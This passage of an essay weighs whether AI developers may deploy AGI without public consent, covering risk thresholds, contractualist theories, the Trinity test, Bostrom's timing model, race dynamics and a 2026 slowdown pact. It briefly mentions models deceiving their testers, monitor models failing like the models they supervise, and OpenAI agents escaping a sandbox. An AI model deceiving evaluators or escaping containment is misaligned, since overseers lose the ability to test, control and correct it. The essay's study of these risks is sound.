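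Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths has to treat these releases as equally bad, but many people would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a smaller example, a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second option has the lower expected number of deaths, but a cautious person might still prefer the first to avoid risking a large disaster.

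Extinction would also prevent all future lives. Häggström cites Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that Earth could hold 10<sup>16</sup> future people. Counting them raises the shared risk's expected loss from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. Häggström considers this an impractical detour when people alive today are in danger. He is also wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. A wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War, and crossing a street also carries some minute risk of starting a global catastrophe. A person who took every such calculation literally could never leave the house. He therefore takes the figure of 8,000 seriously but does not treat it as decisive.

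### A limit on the risk to any one person

Nozick was not convinced by the obvious proposal to permit only risks below a set threshold. People who believe in rights usually think that stealing even a pin violates them. Since they set no minimum size for harms that are certain, it would be odd to set one for harms that are merely possible.

Regulators still set thresholds because they have to decide which factories may open. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for the general public, where others expose people to a danger for society's benefit. Workers may face ten times that risk. HSE treats a risk below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, whoever creates the risk must assess it properly and reduce it as far as is reasonably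 practicable. For comparison, the gas supply killed about one person in 1.5 million in Britain each year in the late 1990s.

A one-in-a-million annual risk of death from AGI would be at the edge of what Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls broadly acceptable. If everyone in Britain faced that risk independently, about 70 people there would be expected to die in a year, and the limit on individual risk would not rule out those deaths.

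HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk to be just tolerable. A common way to extend such a limit is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. For 8 billion deaths, the limit would be one chance in 800 billion per year, and the shared risk from AGI would be 800,000 times too high. This applies the method far beyond its purpose, since HSE warns that its figures may not suit even a burst dam. But HSE also accepts that society may refuse some hazards because the consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are.

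These refinements hardly matter to someone who agrees with Häggström that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. A 10% chance of extinction over a century averages about 1 in 1,000 per year, which is ten times the limit for the public.

A threshold can also allow too much total risk if companies apply it to each product separately. Häggström considered a limit of a 2% risk of human extinction per release. If every new model from every company carried the full 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases. A single annual limit on the combined risk from all AI systems would prevent this, but somebody would then have to divide the allowance among competitors.

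### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

A numerical limit on risk ignores who benefits from it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson treats who benefits as central. He thinks that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that stronger reasons can override it. According to his entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if society shares out risks and benefits fairly and she gains from the arrangement.

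Driving is the simplest case. You and I endanger each other on the way to work, but we both travel faster than we would on foot. Hansson also allows people to exchange different kinds of risk and benefit. A woman who never drives still benefits from ambulances and delivery vans, and her gas boiler puts the family next door at some risk. The revolver fails the test because the sleeping stranger gets nothing from it.

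Whether AGI would satisfy Hansson's rule depends on the arrangements around it. The bookkeeper in Lisbon cannot impose a comparable risk on the shareholders of an AI company. She may get better medicine from AGI, or she may only lose her job. A government could make the exchange better for her, for instance by taxing the companies and paying people who lose their work. A developer could therefore satisfy the rule in principle without anyone's consent, though not by its own efforts.

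Hansson's rule distinguishes the two releases less clearly. Each person faces the same chance of death in both, and could receive the same benefits in return. The shared risk might seem fairer, because nobody would die while others benefited. But when a car kills a pedestrian, the system of exchanges continues. Her family can receive support through it, and engineers can redesign the junction. Extinction would end the system that was supposed to justify the risk. Hansson's rule could be amended to require that the system be able to survive its own failures, and it seems to need some such amendment to cover AGI.

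### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right only if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so they would save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a headache. They disagree about what counts as a complaint when harm is possible but not certain.

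Johann Frick evaluates a risky act by each person's prospects before it is done. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains this view with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die. Frick chooses the riskier vaccine. If death is worth 0, life with a paralysed leg 8 and full health 10, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. The doctors could truthfully tell every family, including the bereaved ones, that they had chosen the vaccine that gave their child the best prospects.

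Contractualists who judge by outcomes choose the first vaccine because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one who cannot use a leg, even though nobody knows yet which children will die.

Under Frick's approach, both AGI releases are fairly easy to justify. Each person can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and most people accept risks like that for small conveniences. It makes no difference whether the risks are independent or shared, because each person's prospects are the same either way. Even someone who gained nothing from AGI would have only a weak complaint. At a 10% risk of death, the complaint would be very strong, and the developer would need to show that someone else would lose even more by waiting.

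Rüger thinks this approach gives too much weight to ignorance about who will be harmed. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one thin and 25 thick. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the thin box, killing the person inside, or at all the other boxes, disfiguring 25 people and reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists of both kinds will spare her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, every hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots at the thin box, at about 9.6 compared with 9.5. Frick's approach then permits you to let the villain kill someone you would have spared if the glass had been clear.

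A developer that relied on Frick's reasoning would have a similar incentive not to find out who would be harmed. As long as nobody knew which 8,000 people would die, it could tell everyone that their risk was tiny. If it learned that the victims would mostly be, say, patients with a certain heart condition, those patients would have a much stronger complaint.

Judging by outcomes avoids this problem but has a stranger one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) compares two ways of stopping a disaster that each expose each of 40 million Californians to a one-in-40-million chance of death. In the first, a gun points at each person and may fire independently of the rest, so there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies. In the second, the government releases a gas that will almost certainly be harmless but has a one-in-40-million chance of killing everybody. The expected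 number of deaths is one in both cases.

A contractualist who judges by outcomes has to discount a complaint when the harm may never happen. With the guns, the complaint of whoever turns out worst off keeps 63% of its full strength. With the gas, no one's complaint keeps more than one 40-millionth, since either everyone dies or no one does. Steuwer concludes that these contractualists should accept the gas. They could object to it by adding the 40 million tiny complaints together, but contractualists reject such addition when the complaints are this weak.

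Applied to AGI, this reasoning would forbid the release that causes 8,000 scattered deaths and could allow the one that risks extinction. Most people who worry about AGI think nearly the opposite. This looks like a defect in the theory rather than a reason to worry less about extinction. Under the theory, only each person's individual complaint counts, so the fact that nobody would be left carries no weight.

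Compensation might offer a compromise between banning a risky activity and ignoring its victims. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when part of an aeroplane falls on his field. He is one of ten million people living under flight paths, each with a lifetime risk of one in a million. If Jeb's complaint is only about the risk he faced beforehand, he is owed a millionth of what an arm is worth, or £1 if the right sum is £1 million. Endörfer finds this callous, and argues that people who judge by outcomes can explain why Jeb should get the whole amount. A developer could promise full compensation to the families of 8,000 people, but could not do so for a risk that everyone shares.

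### When nobody knows the odds

These verdicts all assume a risk of one in a million, but nobody has a reliable figure for AGI. An inspector cannot check an unknown risk against HSE's limit. Hansson's rule requires the arrangement to benefit the bookkeeper, which is hard to establish without knowing what she stands to lose. Frick relies on the probabilities that the evidence supports, so he can still reach a verdict, but it will depend on whose estimate he uses. An optimist's estimate of one in a million and Häggström's double-digit percentages lead to opposite verdicts.

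A precise estimate from the developer would not entirely solve this problem. Hansson observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts have made mistakes before, and that for everyone else the chance of another mistake may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a company calculates that its system has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious error. The public should then worry much more about an error in the calculation than about the calculated risk.

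Safety engineers know that backups can fail together. If a factory has three safety valves and each fails one time in a thousand, all three will fail together only one time in a billion, provided the failures are independent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single fire could destroy all three if they are in the same hall. Similarly, if an AI company uses one model to supervise another and trained both in much the same way, the supervisor may fail for the same reason as the model it supervises.

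### What the physicists calculated before and after Trinity

The Trinity test is a rare case in which scientists tried to calculate a risk to everyone on Earth. They wanted to know whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with each other and release enough energy to make the surrounding air react too. The reactions would spread only if they gave each new region of air more energy than it lost. Most of the loss would come from electrons, which absorb heat and radiate it away.

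In the report mentioned earlier, the physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the energy losses were always greater than the gains, even though they had deliberately exaggerated the danger. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose a value that made ignition more likely, and they assumed that nitrogen reacted more readily than was realistic.

The physicists still left some questions open. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. The margin of safety shrank as the assumed temperature rose, although only bombs much larger than those then planned could have made the air that hot. The physicists also mentioned a remote possibility of the air burning in some more complicated way. They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

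Häggström writes as though the project went ahead despite the report's request for further work. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, the year after the test. The people who approved Trinity relied on earlier calculations, which physicists had begun in 1942. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski's work had settled the question, according to an extract that undefined314 posted on Physics Forums. The physicists seem to have been confident in 1945, but to have thought a year later that the question still deserved more checking.

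They settled it among themselves. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, later wrote that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. If so, the shared risk in the AGI example would fall below his threshold. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, gave the final order on the morning of 16 July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative.

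Häggström compares the physicists' caution to that of OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which described the model as "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for more research. The physicists had much better grounds for their "probably", despite the similar wording. They knew what would have to happen for the fire to spread and could use a pessimistic value for each uncertain number. AI developers have test results, but no comparable theory of how a model might escape control.

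### Who has to prove what

If nobody knows the odds, much depends on who has to produce the evidence. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than a hundred people. The next year Congress required drug makers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. But when Congress passed a law on industrial chemicals in 1976, it let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market and left the regulator largely responsible for finding evidence against them.

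Häggström wants AI companies, like drug makers, to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. A good argument for this is that one of the two possible mistakes does more harm than the other. If engineers suspect a fault in an aircraft engine, they can delay the flight and find nothing wrong, or let it take off and discover the fault in the air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show why scientific standards of proof can be wrong for practical decisions. Scientists try hard not to announce effects that do not exist, so they may take years to confirm a danger. If an airline waited for that level of proof before delaying flights, some of its planes would crash.

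A developer might reply that nobody can prove a system safe, so the demand for proof amounts to a ban. Häggström partly supports this reply, arguing that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will face and that a model may deceive its testers. If he is right, no company can meet the burden by testing alone, and none could deploy AGI until someone invented a better method.

Drug makers have to produce the evidence a regulator specifies, for a particular dose and group of patients, but they do not have to prove that their products are harmless. TGN1412, for example, seriously harmed volunteers in a clinical trial. AI companies could reasonably ask for a specification too. It would have to state how small a risk must be to be acceptable, so shifting the burden of proof to the companies does not remove the need for a threshold.

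Critics who want companies to bear this burden often appeal to the precautionary principle. The legal version is milder than its reputation because it allows governments to act without proof of harm but does not oblige anyone to prove safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that treaties since 1992 have applied the principle where scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect a danger to health or the environment but cannot yet show that it exists. Governments may then take measures against the danger, and often should. After the Hugging Face breach, reasonable grounds for suspecting AGI would be hard to deny, though the measures could range from closer monitoring to a ban.

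A stronger version would forbid a technology until its makers had shown that it could not cause serious harm. The standard objection is that this rule would also have forbidden many things people are glad to have. According to HSE, electricity kills about one person in a million each year, and it saves many more by providing light, heat and life support. Before air bags became common around 1990, engineers tested them on dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The bags still injured people, mostly slightly, and engineers fixed many of the problems only by studying real accidents. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary rule would forbid refusing a technology too, since refusal has risks of its own that nobody can rule out.

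Another question is how much evidence should trigger the principle. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues for a duty of caution about AGI based partly on evolutionary history. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten themselves. Klotz suggests that even an AGI with good goals might inherit this weakness. The idea is interesting, but it relies on a single generally intelligent species, which has not died out, and a regulator who acted on evidence like this would restrict a great many technologies. Klotz does not want AI research to stop.

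These objections succeed against a rule that demands proof of safety for everything, but they are weaker against one limited to harms that would strike everyone at once and leave no chance to correct the mistake. Electricity and air bags killed or injured people in separate accidents, so engineers could learn from each one and save others, whereas igniting the atmosphere would have left nobody to learn from it. The narrower rule would not restrict most technologies, and would apply to AGI only if there were reasonable grounds to suspect that it could cause such harm.

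A developer could meet this standard, perhaps with something like the Trinity calculation, in which the result is still safe when every doubtful number takes its worst plausible value. No developer has produced such a calculation for AGI.

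## Whether expected benefits or competition can justify going ahead

A developer that cannot show AGI to be safe might still defend deploying it without anyone's consent. It could argue that delay would also lead to deaths, because AGI might cure diseases that people are dying of. It could also argue that a competitor will deploy AGI anyway, so holding back would achieve nothing or would let a worse developer deploy it first.

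### Bostrom's case that waiting kills

Yampolskiy has compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, answers that it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a revolution in medicine nearly everyone now alive will die within a century. Bostrom still thinks superintelligence could destroy humanity, but he argues that the possible gain may be worth the danger.

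His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at an average of about 1,400 more years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy whenever

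(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's model of that choice, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r),

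where m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a risk of about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the chance of killing everyone by roughly two percentage points. But about 2.5% of the population would die of other causes during that year, and most of them would have survived the launch.

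At that rate of progress, developers should wait eight months if the risk is 20% and more than nine years if it is 50%. If research made no progress, launching at once would be best even at a 95% risk, because people would go on dying during the delay while the risk stayed the same.

Changing one assumption can reverse these results. At a 50% risk with no progress, launching at once is best if people value all future years equally, but never launching is best if they discount them at 3% a year. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. An online copy has "plausible" instead, which fits the calculations better.

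Bostrom favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the finished system to test. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause instead does most good at the start of a period of rapid progress. After about month 16 in that scenario, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little risk remains for research to prevent. Bostrom's late pause can still be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive, but nobody knows whether they will.

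### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only people alive today. In a 2003 paper, he also counted future people and showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Some gambles could still be justified when future people count, because superintelligence might reduce other dangers to humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, but warned that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept a higher risk.

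A reader who commented on the online copy objected that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Under his simplest model, if medieval people had been offered a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 96% chance of extinction, they should have accepted, and nobody alive now would exist. Earlier in the same discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, only that it might form part of a more complicated view and is worth working out. Philosophers normally do this, but he also concludes, without that qualification, that surgery is the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence, and readers could easily take that as his overall verdict.

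Bostrom's averages also don't show who gains and who loses. He notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would be an improvement if the rest lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would approve of this. Frick evaluates risks by each person's prospects beforehand, which would make such a launch hard to condemn as long as nobody knew who would die.

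People also differ in how long they can wait. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with five years to live does best if the launch is immediate, while someone with sixty years left does best if it happens in almost thirteen years. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, and thinks that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. The surgery analogy is weakest here because somebody has to choose one launch date for the whole world, whereas a heart patient can choose a date that suits her.

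People may not want what Bostrom's formula counts as good for them. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom judges outcomes mostly by how long and how well people live, and ignores most of their other preferences, including concern for future generations. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should want an earlier launch than his students do, but he doesn't. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

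He may be wrong about that, since some people would surely accept, especially if they were dying. But the available polling supports caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a survey in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Respondents might answer differently if the question mentioned a cure for ageing.

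Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. A commenter similarly complained that Bostrom lets a social planner decide about the surgery instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that his analysis could inform it. This is a large concession, because if the patient decides, his calculations give people reasons to agree to superintelligence but do not permit a developer to go ahead when people refuse.

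### Aaronson's 2% and how quickly it runs out

Someone who finds Bostrom's percentages absurd might still accept a smaller risk. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%.

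Some readers took this as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that he had meant only the risk he would accept. He then estimated a similar chance, about 2%, that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. A company cannot apply that figure to each release separately, because the risks accumulate. If each of 35 releases carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all would be only 49% (0.98<sup>35</sup>). Keeping the total risk to 2% would mean limiting each release to about 0.06%.

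The risks of successive releases might not be independent, because the danger might depend mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods give models dangerous goals. Surviving the first few releases would then be some evidence that later ones were safe, and the total risk would be lower. But a more capable system can fail in ways that its predecessors could not, so a developer should not rely much on this evidence.

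Aaronson's original definition makes it harder for the companies to justify going ahead. He would accept a 2% risk for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, and no single release has supplied those. A company that took a 2% risk with GPT-5 would have taken the most risk he would accept and produced only a better chatbot.

Faust staked his own soul, but deploying artificial general intelligence would also put other people at risk. Aaronson can say what risk he would accept for himself, but others may have much lower limits, and a developer would need a reason to apply Aaronson's limit to them.

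### Patients who refuse

Doctors normally may not impose a treatment on a patient just because it would help. In 2002 an English court ruled that a hospital had acted unlawfully by keeping a paralysed woman on a ventilator after she asked doctors to turn it off. She was likely to die without it, but she was competent to refuse. If deploying AGI is like performing surgery, the same rule seems to forbid imposing it on people who refuse.

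Governments sometimes take public health measures without each person's consent. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that let towns require smallpox vaccination, and Henning Jacobson, who had refused, had to pay a $5 fine. Many towns also add fluoride to the water supply without asking each resident. An unvaccinated person can infect others, and a waterworks cannot easily send fluoride to only some homes.

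AGI resembles these cases in that anyone who vetoed it would also withhold its cures from people who wanted them, whereas the woman on the ventilator was refusing treatment only for herself. A man dying of motor neurone disease and the bookkeeper in Lisbon could each fairly ask why the other should decide for them. A rule that each patient decides about their own treatment cannot settle this, because nobody can deploy AGI for him without exposing her to its effects.

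But by 1905 doctors had been using smallpox vaccine for more than a century and knew that its risks were small. An elected legislature had passed the law, and Jacobson could challenge it in court. These facts help explain why the fine was acceptable. A company that deploys AGI on its own authority cannot point to anything similar, and it would be exposing everyone to an untried technology that might kill them all.

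Most people also think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to save someone else. An ambulance driver may go through a red light to save a patient, though this puts pedestrians at some risk. Few people would let the driver take a short cut along a crowded pavement, even with several patients on board. So benefits to some people can justify imposing some risk on others, but the limit is surely far below the 19% at which Bostrom's formula can favour a launch. Someone who cares only about the number of years people live will reject the distinction between endangering and failing to save, but will then struggle to explain what the hospital did wrong in 2002.

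### Whether narrow AI could provide the cures

The appeal to benefits also depends on people needing AGI to get them. Yampolskiy's preference for narrow systems, such as those that predict how proteins fold, is partly an answer to this. If narrow systems could deliver most of the medical progress, people could refuse AGI without accepting 170,000 deaths a day for ever.

Bostrom concedes that effective anti-ageing treatments, from specialised AI or ordinary research, could push the best launch date back considerably. He imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, during which fewer people would die than in ten years at present rates. A well-founded expectation of the treatments could justify waiting even before they exist, because it would already raise people's life expectancy.

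Bostrom does not estimate how likely this is, even though his conclusion depends heavily on it. He says only that it is more plausible if AGI is decades away. He doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach patients. This is a fair point, but the same delays apply to treatments that a superintelligence designs, unless it finds a faster way to test them or people agree to take them untested.

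Relying on narrow AI instead also has problems. An AI system that could find a drug, plan the trials and interpret the results might need too many abilities to count as narrow. Specialised systems can also be dangerous, and Bostrom mentions that they might help more people make biological weapons. Still, narrow AI only has to help the sick enough to make waiting for AGI tolerable, even if it can't do everything AGI could. A developer that argues for AGI on behalf of the dying should be able to explain why general systems are a better use of its money than narrow ones.

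### If someone else would deploy it anyway

A developer might admit that the benefits do not justify the risk but argue that restraint is pointless because a competitor will deploy AGI anyway. To support this argument, the developer would have to show that a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at about the same time, whatever the developer does.

It is hard to show that competition justifies going ahead. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is a few months ahead, and that a few months of research on a finished system could make it much safer. If so, even a short delay is worthwhile. Rivals also respond to each other. Aaronson's friends accused OpenAI of drawing Google into a race by teaming up with Microsoft. If they were right, OpenAI's choices made its competitors more dangerous.

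The claim that a rival would deploy AGI anyway also conflicts with the appeal to benefits. If it is true, AGI's cures would arrive without the developer, who would save only the people who would have died in the meantime. The developer cannot take credit for all the good AGI does while insisting that the harm would have happened regardless. Even if the claim is true, it is a poor excuse, just as a man who robs an unlocked house is still a thief if another burglar was about to rob it.

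The argument that a worse actor would otherwise win is a better defence because it gives a positive reason to go ahead. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he declines, the job will probably go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal. Many people think George should take the job, though Williams thought this was much less obvious than it looks. But taking the job helps only if George then works more slowly than the other chemist would have. A developer that works as fast as the rival it fears cannot claim this advantage.

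The developer would also need evidence that the rival would otherwise win, that the rival would behave worse, and that competing does not just make the rival hurry. The defence also assumes that whoever builds AGI can control it. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters much less who builds one.

Americans in this debate usually name China as the worse actor. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company whose head had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

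Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think racing is the wrong response. The United States might lose, a country that feared its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might start a war, and both countries might cut corners on safety and lose control of what they built. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American race could provoke China to join one. Alibaba's plan counts somewhat against this, but one company's investments are weak evidence of what the Chinese government intends.

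### Five careful developers and one mistake

Even a careful, well-meaning developer could deploy a dangerous AGI. Bostrom and two other philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, so the most optimistic of them in effect decides for all. Suppose AGI is in fact too dangerous to deploy, and five developers each judge its safety independently. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and deploys it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. With ten developers, the chance is 65%.

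If the five agreed to follow the majority, three of them would have to be wrong at once for deployment to go ahead, and the chance of that would be below 1%. Real developers' errors would not be independent, since they use similar tests and read the same research. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 10% with or without the agreement. The real chance under the agreement is probably between these two figures, so a common rule would help, but by less than it would if the errors were independent.

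The unilateralist's curse does not support the competition defence, even though it implies that somebody is likely to deploy if there are enough developers. The 41% figure assumes that each of the five developers acts on its own judgment of safety. If all five think AGI is too dangerous, but each deploys it because it expects the others to, their expectations raise the chance of deployment to 100%.

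### How far developers could agree to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 senior employees at several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as reported in Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, publicly agreed the same day.

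Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman also said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to offer customers less. Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them, and thought the companies would need a waiver from antitrust law before they could agree how fast to go. Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to hold off until the government granted it. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit.

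Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A court would have to decide whether those statements amount to an agreement, since executives can each say that slowing down would be wise without promising one another to do it.

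According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. So even if they win, a developer could still pause alone. OpenAI did so that same month, announcing a second pause in training after its agents again escaped from a sandbox.

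The Trump administration dismissed the request for a waiver as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, presumably meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks. Miller, a lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that antitrust law already allows more joint safety work than the dispute suggests. If Miller is right, the law is a weak excuse for not sharing safety research, though an agreement on release dates would probably carry more legal risk.

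A lawful agreement might still not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps growing. A developer behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years of full compliance. Breaking the agreement would therefore become more tempting.

Despite these difficulties, the competition defence is weaker for the companies that said publicly in September that they want to slow down. OpenAI cannot easily argue that Anthropic would deploy AGI anyway when both have said this. It could reply that it does not trust Anthropic, or that it worries about a competitor in China, but it would then need evidence of what that competitor would do if OpenAI waited.

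## Why asking every person fails, and whether use or hypothetical agreement can stand in

A developer that cannot justify deploying AGI by its benefits or by pointing to competitors could try to get the agreement that critics say is missing. The most direct way would be to ask everyone, but nobody can deploy AGI only for the people who say yes.

Hansson argued in 2006 that this leaves two ways to run the procedure, both of which fail. If every affected person can stop the project by refusing, a single refusal ends it. If the project can go ahead despite refusals, the procedure isn't informed consent, because, in a phrase Häggström quotes, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Hansson therefore thought informed consent was unsuitable for decisions about whole groups, though it might still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

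He also objected that consent comes too late, because people can only accept or refuse what others have already designed, while those affected by an engineering project may want a say in which project gets built. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, explained why this matters more for technology than for medicine. Patients rarely dispute that curing disease is worthwhile, so they can focus on whether to accept the treatment. Opponents of masts for video-capable phones also disputed the purpose, calling the masts "games-antennas for addicted consumers". The bookkeeper in Lisbon might likewise welcome software that checks her figures but see no need for AGI.

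Asveld recommended a more extensive procedure for technology, in which people can question a project's purpose but have less power over the outcome than patients do. This seems sensible, but by Hansson's standard it is no longer informed consent.

### Eight billion chances to refuse

Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing AGI. About 8,000 refusals would be expected. If people decided independently, the chance that nobody refused would be

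(1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>8,000,000,000</sup>,

or roughly 1 in 10<sup>3474</sup>. For unanimity to be as likely as not, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

Small groups can sometimes agree unanimously. On a street of 100 residents who each have a 1% chance of refusing, everyone agrees 37% of the time. People influence each other, so refusals would cluster, and the odds of everyone in the world agreeing would be better than the formula gives. But a refusal rate of one in a million is unrealistically low, given how many Americans favoured holding back superintelligence in the survey mentioned earlier.

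Not everyone could answer, either. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and those not yet born cannot be asked at all. Giving everyone a veto would also invite bargaining. A farmer who owns the last field a railway needs can demand far more than the field is worth, and each of 8 billion people would be in the same position.

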